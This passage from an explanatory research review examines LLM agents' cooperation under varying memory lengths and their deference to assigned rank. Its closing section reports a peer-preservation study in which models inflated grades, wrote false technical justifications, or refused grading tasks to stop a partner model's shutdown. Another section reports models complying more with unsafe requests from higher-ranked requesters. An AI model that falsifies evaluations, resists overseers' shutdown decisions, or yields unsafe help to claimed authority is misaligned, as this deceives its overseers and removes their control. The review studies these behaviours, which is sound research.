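This doesn't show that the agents made good use of their shared past, because they could do well in most of the episodes without it. Goel and Zhu therefore wrote five harder scenarios that follow on from earlier ones. In one, a character at a trivia night wants an answer from a friend on the opposing team, who had asked the character for one in an earlier episode. One human participant reminded the friend of that favour and got the answer.

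People's goal scores stayed high in these scenarios, while the agents' dropped to between 6.6 and 6.9. GPT-4o scored 6.9 with summaries and 5.9 with no memory.

Part of the gap between people's and agents' scores may come from who they played against. One friend wants the answer and the other wants to withhold it, so two equally skilled agents can't both score 10, but a person can score 10 by outwitting an agent.

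### Up to 500 rounds with the same partner

Mixing up 40 different conversations can't be the problem in a game that has two possible moves and never changes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of the same model play such games against each other for up to 500 rounds. They varied the history length, which is the number of past rounds shown in the prompt, from 0 to 80. The agents knew that there was a 99% chance of another round, and their instructions were to maximise their total over the long run. There were four games:

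- **Prisoner's dilemma.** This works like A and B's weekly checks, with 200 points each for mutual cooperation and 100 each for mutual defection.
- **Public goods game.** Three players each keep a point or put it into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. If the claims differ, both get the lower one, plus 2 for whoever made it and minus 2 for the other player. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
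- **Trust game.** An investor decides whether to entrust money to a partner, who decides whether to share the return. They get 10 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if neither does.

Seven open models and four games make 28 settings. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves in some of them.

| Model and game | Length 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
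| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2 | 100 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 25.9 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 34.7 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |

Liu and colleagues report that cooperation fell with longer histories in 18 settings. In the other 10, it stayed at 95% or more from history length 2 upward, except when Qwen dipped to 90% in the trust game. They write that cooperation in these 10 settings stayed high at every history length, but with no history, only one of them reached 95%.

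The 18 declines also differ a lot in size. In 11 of them, cooperation fell by more than half between lengths 2 and 80, but Mistral's cooperation in the trust game fell by just three points.

No model stayed cooperative in every game. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated perfectly in the prisoner's dilemma but hardly at all in the trust game. Even five rounds of history could be enough to reduce cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 85% of its moves when it saw three rounds and in 36% when it saw five.

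### One lapse in a short and a long window

Suppose A and B check each other's figures every week. In week 4, A is overloaded and only skims B's. B notices and skims A's in return in week 5.

If each agent sees only the last two weeks, A's lapse drops out of view in week 7 and B's retaliation in week 8, so a couple of careful weeks are enough to give them a clean record again. If they see the last 80 weeks, A's lapse stays in the prompt until week 84. Each time B reads it, B has a reason to retaliate, and each retaliation adds another bad week for both to read. This is roughly how Liu and colleagues explain the collapse.

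Their explanation is incomplete, because a longer window can also include more good weeks. After 78 good weeks and two bad ones, an agent with the long window sees a record that is 97.5% good, while an agent with the short window sees only the two bad weeks. If agents judged by proportions, as in the beta formula, the one with the longer memory should forgive more easily.

The explanation therefore works best if the trouble starts early, before there is a good record to outweigh it. In week 3, an agent with room for 80 weeks of history still has only two. If things go badly then, the long window preserves the bad start. Early luck would also explain why repeated runs differed so much. Llama-4-Scout's average of 46% in the public goods game at length 80 has a standard deviation of 24 points across three runs, compared with 0.2 points at length 2.

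Gemma-3-12B's written reasoning in the trust game differed between short and long histories. With a history length of 2, it responded to a defection by switching to cooperation, to break the pattern and perhaps get the other player to cooperate more. With a history length of 80, in round 256, it responded to the other player's repeated defection by continuing to defect for a steady 4 points per round, instead of the 10 it could have had.

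Defecting was the best reply to a partner whose behavior would never change. But the partner was another copy of Gemma that saw the same record, so each agent may have been defecting mainly because the other was.

### Changing what the agents remember

Liu and colleagues replaced parts of the history to test whether its length or its content makes agents worse partners. In the trust game with a history length of 80, they kept the most recent rounds and filled the rest of the window with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. The table gives cooperation rates in percent.

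| Model | 2 real rounds only | 80 real rounds | 40 real, 40 invented | 2 real, 78 invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 31.6 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0 | 2.2 | 11.6 | 87.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 84.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 13.5 | 36.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 28.5 | 45.4 |

The prompts in the last three columns are equally long, so length alone can't be the cause. All five models also cooperated more when the prompt included 78 invented good rounds than when it included no older rounds.

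The experiment doesn't show why. The models may have inferred that their partner was trustworthy, or just continued the pattern that filled most of the prompt. Inventing a good record for the partner isn't a remedy, since an agent given that record would go on trusting a partner that cheats.

Liu and colleagues also grouped agents with different memory lengths. In a three-player public goods game with GPT-OSS-20B, an agent that saw two rounds cooperated 38% of the time, while its two partners, which saw 80, cooperated 5%. The gap was 22 percentage points for Mistral and 5 for Gemma, but almost nothing for the two Llama models. With Llama-4-Scout, mixed groups cooperated more than groups in which every agent had a short memory.

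In the trust game, the long-memory agent cooperated less with all five models tested, by 10 to 28 points. This is weaker evidence because the long-memory agent was always Player 2. If Player 2 is the partner who can keep the investor's money, Player 2 gains from defecting in any single round, whatever the investor does. Swapping the roles would show how much of the gap comes from memory.

### Training a model to look ahead

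In another test, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of reasoning from the public goods game, chosen for their focus on future rounds and long-term benefits. At length 80, the trained model cooperated more in all four games. The gain ranged from 14.7 points in the prisoner's dilemma (from 85.3% to 100%) to 79.3 points in the traveler's dilemma (from 16.6% to 95.9%). The model's scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding hardly changed.

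Training on one game carried over to three others with different moves, which is impressive, but 98% of the selected reasoning ended in a decision to cooperate. Liu and colleagues chose the examples for their style, not the decision, and acknowledge that the two are hard to separate. The model may have learned to think about the future, or to cooperate whatever happens, which would make it easy to exploit. Testing it against an opponent that always defects would help distinguish these explanations, since an agent that thinks ahead should stop cooperating.

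Despite the improvement, between 12% and 25% of the trained model's runs in the traveler's dilemma collapsed into defection at lengths 5, 20 and 40.

### Answering without reasoning

In the results so far, the models had to write out their reasoning before each move. When Liu and colleagues asked only for the move, Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the trust game at length 80 rose from 6.9% to 100%, and Qwen's cooperation in the traveler's dilemma rose from 8% to 85%.

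They picked these examples as the game in which reasoning hurt each model most. Averaging all 28 settings in their tables gives a smaller but still clear effect:

| | Length 2 | Length 80 |
|---|---|---|
| With written reasoning | 77% | 50% |
| Without | 75% | 60% |

Longer histories did about half as much damage when the models didn't reason. Liu and colleagues suggest that models list past defections when they reason, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

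Cooperation can also collapse without reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 91% to 2% in the trust game. Skipping reasoning didn't make agents wiser, either. At a history length of 80, Gemma without reasoning cooperated in every round of the traveler's dilemma and in none of the public goods game, which looks more like a fixed habit than a judgement about its partner. With reasoning, it contributed to the public pool 53% of the time.

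### Did the agents become paranoid?

In their abstract, Liu and colleagues link the breakdown to a loss of forward-looking intent "rather than rising paranoia". But one of their graphs shows a "paranoia ratio" rising as the history gets longer.

Most of the contradiction comes from the name. The researchers counted defensive words such as "risk" and "betray", and cooperative words such as "trust" and "mutual", and calculated

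$$\text{paranoia ratio} = \frac{\text{defensive words}}{\text{defensive words}+\text{cooperative words}}$$

With longer histories, the agents wrote less about working together rather than more about betrayal. In GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, defensive words fell slightly between history lengths 2 and 80, from 14.4 to 12.9 per thousand, while cooperative words fell much further, from 35.6 to 15.3. The ratio rose from 0.29 to 0.49 because its denominator shrank. In the other four models analysed this way, defensive words changed by at most 7%.

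This doesn't show that the change in reasoning caused the change in behaviour, because agents in a long run of mutual defection have less cooperation to write about. Another of Liu and colleagues' comparisons has the same problem. It found that models wrote more forward-looking words in the settings where cooperation survived, but the list of such words includes "maintain cooperat", which an agent is more likely to write when there is cooperation to maintain. The training experiment is better evidence of causation because it changed the reasoning first.

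### A crowd that can walk away

*How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) reports a similar decline among 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents could move toward or away from each other on a plane, and they played the prisoner's dilemma with whoever was nearby. Each agent saw up to three past encounters with each neighbour.

| Past encounters shown | Cooperation, agents with assigned personalities | Cooperation, no personalities |
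|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

Hishiki and colleagues' agents cooperated most with no history, whereas nearly all the models in *The Memory Curse* cooperated least with no history. The experiments differ, however, in what "0" means. Hishiki and colleagues' agents could still see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating or defecting, so their zero is closer to a history length of 1.

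Half the agents in this simulation started as defectors by chance, and the program reversed 3% of all later decisions at random. A longer history therefore included more of these accidents.

Personality made the effect much worse. Agents assigned low agreeableness or high neuroticism were more likely to defect, and Hishiki and colleagues think these agents spread distrust to the others. Designers who vary agents' personalities for realism may therefore also need to shorten their memory.

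### What the classical theory promises

These results support part of the argument that selfish agents can cooperate only if they remember what the other did. In *The Memory Curse*, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the trust game rose from 3% with no history to 83% with a single remembered round.

Remembering one round is also enough for the argument. If both agents follow the rule "cooperate if we both cooperated last time, and otherwise defect", one defection leads to mutual defection in every later round. This threat is as severe as one from an agent that remembers everything.

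In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of the argument. Selfish players can sustain an outcome in the repeated game if it is better for every player than a stable outcome of the single game and if another round is likely enough. As in the weekly checks, permanent defection is also stable, and a long record of defections can leave agents stuck in it.

Research on simpler agents and on people has found mixed effects of memory on cooperation. Hishiki and colleagues cite six studies in which memory supports cooperation, three in which a long memory hurts it or an intermediate length works best, and three in which the effect depends on the game or the population. Ma and colleagues (2021), whose experiment *The Memory Curse* cites, found that people cooperated less when the history they could consult was too long.

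An agent's willingness to forgive seems to matter at least as much as the length of its history. A short history limits grudges like those GPT-4 held in the repeated games of Akata and colleagues (2025), because an agent can't punish what it no longer sees, but it makes less difference to a model that forgives anyway.

### Reputation among strangers

Memory also has to support cooperation between agents that may never meet again. Researchers often study this with the donor game, in which one player can give up points so that another gains more. The recipient gives nothing back, but later donors may reward the first donor's generosity. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an experiment in which donors could see how recipients had recently behaved. Over simulated generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned much more than groups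 of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o agents, so seeing recipients' past behavior was not enough by itself to sustain cooperation.

Tewolde and colleagues compared reputation with repeated play in the same four games as *The Memory Curse*. They used six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. On a scale where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates, the average payoffs were:

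| Arrangement | Payoff |
|---|---|
| A single game | 7% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| New partners each round, with their past moves shown | 32% |
| The same, with the past moves of their earlier partners as well | 23% |

The result in the last row is surprising because the extra information should help. Suppose B defected against C last week. If C is a known cheat, B was punishing it and deserves no blame. An agent can judge this only if it has C's history. In Tewolde and colleagues' proof, agents use this information to label each other good or bad. The actual models did worse with it, perhaps because the longer description was harder for them to interpret.

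Oddly, the models also cooperated less with strangers who had cooperated in the previous round than with strangers who had no record yet.

### Have newer models been tested?

No published test appears to have given frontier models a history of dozens of rounds. Tewolde and colleagues tested histories of only two, three and four rounds, in the prisoner's dilemma. The length of the history made no clear difference to repeated play with one partner, but reputation worked better when the models saw fewer rounds.

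Newer models respond to how a partner behaves. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% of the time with extortionate ones. They also cooperated 62% of the time with partners who had a good reputation, compared with 42% for those with a bad one. Responding this way is sensible, but an agent that answers every defection with another can keep a feud going.

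It is hard to guess what 80 rounds would do to such models. They may reason further ahead, which seemed to protect some of the open models, but they also tend to reason at length before acting, which made matters worse for others. Size doesn't reliably predict the outcome, since GPT-OSS-120B collapsed in three of the four games. Repeating the sweep of history lengths with current models would settle the question for these games.

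### Choosing what to forget

A short window is the simplest protection against old grudges, and it also makes prompts cheaper, but it weakens deterrence when the stakes vary. In the weekly checks, mutual care earns each agent 3 points and a lone skimmer gets 5. If B sees two weeks and skims whenever A's lapse is in view, A gains 2 points by skimming in an ordinary week and then loses 6 while B retaliates, so skimming leaves A worse off. But if one report is worth ten times as much as usual, A gains 20 points by skimming it and still loses only 6. If B saw 80 weeks, A would lose at least 160.

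A designer can reduce this problem by keeping serious betrayals on record for longer than small lapses, as the writers of Prom Week could, but someone has to decide what counts as serious. A forgetting factor, which makes old outcomes fade gradually, also avoids the sudden cut-off. With either method, a patient cheat can still wait for the record to fade.

**A summary** keeps some of the distant past without filling the prompt. "B was careful in 78 of the last 80 weeks" takes one line and shows how rare B's two lapses were. It doesn't show whether they happened a year ago or in the last two weeks, or whether A had skimmed first. An agent that counts B's justified retaliation as an offence may retaliate in turn and prolong the feud. A written summary can include such details, but if the model exaggerates the quarrel, the mistake carries over into later decisions. Goel and Zhu's agents still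 did poorly when they had to use a summary.

**A forgiveness rule** leaves the memory intact and changes the response. If two agents simply copy each other's last move, a single accidental lapse leads to alternating retaliation without end. Suppose instead that B forgives each lapse with probability *q* and otherwise skims once in return. If A skims once on purpose, it gains 2 points and has a 1 − *q* chance of losing 3 the following week. Assuming that the checks are almost certain to continue, skimming doesn't pay as long as

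$$2 \le 3(1-q), \quad\text{or}\quad q \le \tfrac{1}{3}$$

If both agents forgive a third of the time, an accident leads to two retaliations on average before they return to cooperation. But a partner who always skims also goes unpunished a third of the time, and against that partner B averages 0.67 points a week instead of the 1 it would get by always skimming too.

The rule doesn't distinguish an accident from a test of how much B will tolerate. The safe value of *q* also depends on the payoffs, which agents outside a game rarely know exactly. And if the rule is only an instruction in the prompt, the model may find reasons not to follow it after reading about 80 weeks of lapses. Ordinary code around the model can apply the rule more reliably if the designer can define a lapse clearly enough for the code to detect.

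## How assigned status changes who yields and who complies

A partner's title can change how an agent treats it, even if the two have never dealt with each other. If a prompt introduces B as agent A's manager, A may accept B's figure for the travel budget over its own, or carry out a request it would refuse from a trainee. Two experiments from 2026 measured such effects, and the first borrowed its design from research on people.

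### Expectations that confirm themselves

Sociologists noticed that when people of equal standing work on a shared task, a few of them soon do most of the talking and have most of the influence. Who these people are often depends on gender, race or occupation, even when that has nothing to do with the task. Expectation states theory, which Joseph Berger and other sociologists developed, explains this in four steps:

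1. Members notice a characteristic that their society ranks, such as an officer's uniform.
2. They use it to guess how good each person's contributions will be.
3. The person they expect more from gets more chances to speak, speaks more confidently, and receives kinder judgements of the same suggestions.
4. That person therefore gains influence, which seems to confirm the guess.

Berger, Bernard Cohen and Morris Zelditch tested the theory in 1972 on enlisted members of the Air Force, whom they misled about their partners' rank. The participants sat apart and judged whether pictures contained more black or more white, a task on which they could do little better than chance. Each chose, saw the partner's choice, and chose again. Those who believed their partner outranked them gave up their first choice more often, although rank had no bearing on skill at the task.

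### A senior expert and a junior trainee

Barkett (2026) adapted this experiment for pairs of language models in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a master's thesis at Columbia University. Both models read the same film review and rated it from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). They then learned each other's rank, saw both ratings, and could revise their own. As in the original, the instructions described taking the partner's view into account as legitimate and valuable.

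Barkett counted a model as deferring if its final rating moved more than 0.01 toward its partner's first rating. He tested two old OpenAI models, the small GPT-4.1-nano and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, in about 500 trials for each combination of models and ranks.

| First model | Second model | First deferred | Second deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, senior | GPT-4.1-nano, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
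| GPT-4.1-nano, equal rank | GPT-4.1-nano, equal rank | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, senior | GPT-3.5, junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, equal rank | GPT-3.5, equal rank | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, no rank given | GPT-3.5, no rank given | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, junior | GPT-3.5, senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

Rank affected how often identical models yielded. The two copies faced the same disagreements, so the gap of 35 percentage points can't come from one having more chances to yield.

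The wording of the rank mattered too. When Barkett described the partners' credentials in a pilot, such as a PhD and 18 years of experience, the gap was only 6 points, which could easily be chance. The main experiment called one model the "senior expert and team leader" and the other the "junior trainee", and specified whose judgement took precedence. Barkett concludes that the models mostly followed an instruction about whose opinion counts. If so, the 35-point gap measures obedience to the prompt at least as much as respect for a colleague.

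He also argues that language models, unlike people, don't give extra influence to someone whose status is irrelevant to the task. His experiment can't show this, because every rank he assigned concerned skill at judging reviews. A fair test would need an irrelevant status, such as the rank of colonel in a task about rating films. Each pair also met only once, so the experiment doesn't test the part of the theory in which early influence leads to more influence.

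### Did the weaker model know that it was weaker?

GPT-3.5 deferred in 74% to 78% of trials, whatever its rank. Barkett interprets this as ability outweighing status, since a weak model has good reason to defer when a stronger one disagrees, regardless of title.

The numbers fit this explanation poorly. At equal rank, the stronger model yielded to the weaker one almost as often as the weaker one yielded to it. The prompts printed in the thesis also don't identify the partner's model, so GPT-3.5 had little information to use except a single rating.

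The mixed pairs may have deferred more often only because their two models disagreed more often. A model can't move toward its partner if both gave the same first rating, and two copies of one model probably often do. If the equally ranked copies gave the same first rating in 44% of trials, they deferred in about 77% of the rest, the same rate as the mixed pairs. Counting only the trials with a disagreement would show whether this explains the difference.

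Perhaps GPT-3.5 ignored rank, while GPT-4.1-nano did not yield when the prompt made it senior. Giving different ranks to two copies of GPT-3.5 would test this explanation.

A stubborn senior gains influence even if the junior behaves exactly as before. Suppose that two models keep exchanging ratings, and that each time the senior moves a share *a* of the way toward the junior, and the junior a share *b* of the way toward the senior. If their first ratings were *S* and *J*, they end up agreeing on

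$$\frac{b\,S + a\,J}{a+b}$$

Suppose GPT-4.1-nano rates a review 0.2, GPT-3.5 rates it 0.8, and *a* and *b* are proportional to the models' deference rates. At equal rank, the models settle on 0.50. When GPT-4.1-nano is senior, its deference rate drops from 75.7% to 37.1% while GPT-3.5's stays the same, and they settle on 0.39.

This is an improvement only if the senior's first rating was better. Barkett doesn't report whether the revised ratings were more accurate, although every review in the dataset is labeled as positive or negative.

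### Titles in longer discussions

*Belief in Authority* (2026) found a similar pattern in 12-turn conversations between agents that were evaluating something together. It used GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 and compared three sources of power: a formal position (legitimate power), the admiration of others (referent power) and expertise. Experts and admired figures swayed the discussion more than holders of a formal position. Agents with authority kept to their views, while ordinary agents were flexible with everyone rather than actively conforming. The bias towards authority did not appear when the authority gave only neutral responses.

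A designer who wants to reduce the influence of titles should therefore look at the senior agent as well as the junior ones, because telling junior agents to think for themselves does little to change a senior agent that never reconsiders.

Models can also treat being human as a kind of status. Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026), in *DialDefer*, found that attributing a statement to a person instead of a language model shifted models' judgements by 17.7 percentage points, more than any other change they tested. They suggest that models treat disagreeing with a person as worse than disagreeing with an AI.

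### How bosses and subordinates talk

The second experiment used whole conversations. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave agents 14 pairs of occupations, such as principal and teacher, justice and lawyer, or head chef and sous-chef, and gave each agent a short personal description. Three people checked a sample of these pairs and saw a difference in rank in 96.5% of them. Both agents in a conversation ran on the same model, and they talked for 10 to 15 turns.

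Two of the four measures concern style. Earlier research on human groups found that leaders say "we" more and "I" less than other members. GPT-4.1 reproduced this pattern most strongly. "We", "us" and similar words made up 3.66% of its higher-ranked speakers' words, compared with 2.94% for the lower-ranked, while "I" and "me" made up 1.66% compared with 2.32%. GPT-5 and two Llama models also showed significant differences, though for the smaller Llama the gap in "we" words was under two words per thousand. Qwen 2.5 7B and Microsoft's Phi showed no significant difference.

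An earlier study with a similar design, *Are Human Interactions Replicable by Generative Agents?* (2025), got the opposite result. Most models didn't say "we" more as leaders or "I" more as followers. Whether an agent talks like a leader seems to depend on the model and the task.

The other measure of style is how closely speakers match each other's use of eight kinds of common words, such as articles and prepositions. In Vijjini and colleagues' example, pronouns make up 1% of a principal's words when principals talk to each other and 4% of a teacher's words when teachers do. A principal talking to a teacher counts as matching if their share of pronouns is closer to 4% than to 1%, and the teacher counts as matching if theirs is closer to 1%. A speaker's score is the number of word types, out of eight, on which they match.

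The Llama, Qwen and Phi models scored between 6.0 and 7.1, and the GPT models about 4. Lower-ranked speakers scored slightly higher, but none of the gaps between ranks was significant. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* nevertheless reported that lower-ranked agents were more likely to adapt.

High scores on both sides are also odd. If a principal and a teacher each adapted halfway, they would meet at 2.5%, but both count as matching only if they pass each other, with the principal above 2.5% and the teacher below. In the smaller Llama's conversations, both sides scored about 7 out of 8, so they appear to have swapped styles on most of the word types, which is not what people normally mean by mirroring. The GPT models' score of 4 is about what chance would produce.

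### Persuasion and unsafe requests

In the persuasion test, each conversation opened with an argument and an objection from an existing dataset, for example about whether a university should pay for more astronomy. The agents then continued the conversation, and GPT-5 judged whether the listener was at least partly persuaded. In the compliance test, one agent asked the other for something that models are supposed to refuse. A mild example was a dirty joke. GPT-5 judged these conversations too, and counted partial compliance as compliance.

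Each cell in the table gives the rate when the persuader or requester had the lower rank, then the rate when it had the higher rank.

| Model | Persuaded | Complied with an unsafe request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% → 26.6% | 7.0% → 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% → 30.9% | 8.1% → 11.5% |
| Phi | 18.3% → 24.7% | 6.4% → 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% → 18.5% | 5.8% → 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% → 23.2% | 6.1% → 9.8% |
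| GPT-5 | 15.7% → 18.2% | 5.2% → 7.4% |

GPT-5 complied with about two more unsafe requests per hundred when they came from higher-ranked requesters. That is a small change, but it is a 42% increase, which matters for a system that handles millions of requests. Most of this compliance was partial. By the fifth turn, GPT-5 had complied fully with 2.0% of higher-ranked requesters and 1.4% of lower-ranked ones.

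The consistency across models is better evidence than any single row. For GPT-5 alone, a gap of this size would need more than 900 conversations per condition to be statistically significant. But all six models lean the same way on both measures. If rank made no difference, six independent models would have a 1 in 64 chance of all leaning toward the higher rank on a given measure. These six weren't fully independent, since they shared scenarios and a judge.

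People who checked a sample of GPT-5's yes-or-no verdicts agreed with 80% to 83% of them. That leaves a high error rate when only 5% to 12% of requests count as successful. Random errors would tend to hide a real gap rather than create one, but GPT-5 could have been more lenient toward one kind of conversation.

A bigger problem is that reversing the ranks also changes the listener's job, from teacher to principal. A model may play principals as more cautious, whoever is asking. Having the same teacher answer a principal, another teacher and a student would separate the effect of relative rank from that of the listener's job. The request from another teacher is also needed to tell whether a boss's request raises compliance or a subordinate's lowers it.

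### Longer conversations, instructions and bigger models

Vijjini and colleagues report that persuasion and compliance are highest early in a conversation and then decline, but the advantage of higher-ranked requesters hardly changed. Between turns 5 and 15, GPT-5's compliance fell from 7.6% to 7.1% with higher-ranked requesters and from 5.4% to 5.0% with lower-ranked ones.

*Open source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks*, which put open models through an obedience test, describes models that resist at first but gradually comply as an authority increases the pressure over many turns. The pressure may not be the only cause, according to the paper. A test that ends at the first refusal would miss this gradual compliance.

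Instructions helped the GPT models a great deal. Vijjini and colleagues defined each effect in the prompt and asked for a high degree of it, a low degree or none. When the prompt asked for none, GPT-5's compliance dropped to 0.3% for higher-ranked requesters and 0.2% for lower-ranked ones, while the smaller Llama's compliance fell only to 6.8% and 5.3%.

The same kind of instruction had a worse side effect on persuasion. It nearly removed the advantage of rank, but it also made GPT-5 reject almost every argument. GPT-5 accepted 1.8% of arguments from higher-ranked speakers and 1.6% from lower-ranked ones, down from 18.2% and 15.7%. Rabbani and colleagues also found that their attempts to reduce deference could produce excessive scepticism, which at its extreme leaves a checker little more useful than complete deference would.

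Vijjini and colleagues conclude that larger models are less affected by rank, but their evidence is mixed. The persuasion gap shrank from 4.7 to 1.8 points between the small and large Qwen models, and from 4.1 to 3.3 between two Mistral models. For Llama, it apparently shrank from 6.1 to 1.6, but the paper's turn-by-turn results put the larger model's gap at more than 5 points. The larger Llama model's compliance gap is 1.1 points in one table and 2.1 in another, so it is either half the smaller model's or no smaller. GPT-4.1 had the largest compliance gap of the six models in the main comparison, at 3.7 points.

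GPT-5, the newest model in either experiment, is more than a year old. Some evidence suggests that later models remain open to social influence. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found that classic persuasion techniques still raised compliance in Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. These are the smaller models in their families, and the finding covers persuasion in general rather than rank alone.

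### When an agent should yield

Suppose B leads A's team. B can decide that the budget report goes out on Friday, and A should comply even if it preferred Monday. But leading the team doesn't let B decide whether travel cost $40,000. An agent can carry out a legitimate decision and still record that it disagrees about the facts.

On a question of fact, A should yield to whoever is more likely to be right. Say that A gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right and B gets 80%, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that B is right is

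$$\frac{0.8\cdot 0.3}{0.8\cdot 0.3+0.7\cdot 0.2}\approx 0.63$$

so A should switch to B's answer. If B is also right only 70% of the time, the probability is 0.5, and A gains nothing by switching, however grand B's title. A title is useful here only as evidence of accuracy, and A's record of B's past answers is usually better evidence.

Deference costs more in a team. Three independent checkers who are each right 70% of the time reach the right majority verdict 78% of the time. If two of them copy the senior, the team is right only 70% of the time, and its unanimous verdict looks more reliable than it is. Copying pays if the senior is good enough. When the senior is right with probability *s* and the other two with probability 0.7, the majority is right with probability

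$$0.91s + 0.49(1-s) = 0.49+0.42s$$

This is less than *s* once *s* exceeds about 0.84. Below that level, the team does better by voting.

### Separate first answers and verified authority

A team can protect its independent judgements by having every agent answer before it sees the others' answers or ranks. Barkett's models gave separate first ratings but still deferred afterwards, so the first answers help only if the program uses them, for instance by counting them as the votes or by requiring an agent to name the new evidence behind any change. Copies of one model also share many mistakes, so three separate answers from the same model are worth less than the calculation suggests.

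The program could also hide ranks during factual checks and reveal them again when someone has to make a decision. This is similar to hiding the Project Sid chef's opinions of people while he divides the food.

Requests for action need a different safeguard, one outside the language model. *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations* (Dolan, 2026) suggests that protections could weaken if a user claims to be a judge or a doctor. Vijjini and colleagues didn't test this, since they assigned the roles themselves, but the worry is reasonable because fake administrator commands swayed agents in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy experiment. Ordinary code can check a login or a digital signature, so that a claim in a message is never enough to establish someone's rank.

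However, verifying roles would not have changed the result of Vijjini and colleagues' compliance test, because the person making the request in the scenario really was the principal. The system also needs a list of what each role may ask for, just as a practice in Versu limits what a host or a guest can do. Such a list would let a verified principal change the timetable but not authorise an unsafe request.

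*Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) lists compromised human authority and an unclear chain of command among the situations in which deference breaks down. A thief with a manager's password passes the login check, and so does a manager acting under threat. Requiring a second authorised person to approve serious actions makes both situations harder to exploit. It also delays urgent decisions, and a slow chain of command is another of Davidson's hard cases. An agent might reasonably obey a verified stop order immediately but wait for the second approval before doing anything it can't undo. In a hospital or a power station, though, stopping can itself do harm.

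## Favouring a partner with a good record

An agent that grades another agent's work may know how well the two have worked together before. Trust formulas use such records to help an agent choose a partner, but a record has no bearing on whether a particular answer is right. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether the record affects the grade anyway.

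In one task, the grader marked 20 of its partner's answers against a benchmark. The partner would be shut down if it scored below a set threshold, and the researchers had chosen answers that should fail. In another task, the grader had to give a mark from A to C based on a year of financial data. The data showed steady losses, which called for a C, and a C also meant shutdown.

The grader learned about its past with the partner from a company file, from both the file and its instructions, or from a memory summary it retrieved before starting. The record gave the partner a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 (cooperative), 5.2 (mixed) or 2.1 (uncooperative). Nobody asked the grader to protect the partner, and the correct grade was a fail regardless of the trust score.

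### Better record, more protection

All eight models in the study protected their partners to some degree, and one way was to inflate grades. They protected partners with higher trust scores more, but gave some protection even to those with a score of 2.1. The models also resisted the partner's shutdown in other ways, and the paper's highest reported rate, 99%, appears to come from that resistance rather than grade inflation.

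Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, a Fortune article, that the models handled the conflict differently. In its private notes, Gemini 3 Flash weighed scoring accurately against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro wrote elaborate technical justifications for marking wrong answers as correct, and noted that this would lift the partner above the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to complete such tasks, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that its partner deserved an appeal. An open refusal also obstructs the people in charge, but at least they know they don't have a valid grade.

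When a test has a pass mark, a small favour can change the result. Suppose B needs 12 correct answers out of 20 to pass and has 11. If A marks one wrong answer as correct, B's score rises by only five percentage points, but B passes. A check of average scores alone could easily miss this.

### A repeat with five models

Other researchers repeated part of the study later in 2026 with five of the eight models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. In most scenarios, the models again protected a partner more when it had a better record. The results matched less closely in size. Those for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. These comparisons cover grading and other forms of resistance.

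With 50 runs per condition, a measured rate near 50% can be off by about 14 points by chance, so differences under 10 points are unremarkable. The larger differences for Gemini probably have another cause. The original team reran Gemini with its unchanged setup and also got results that differed from its published ones, so Google may have changed the model in the meantime.

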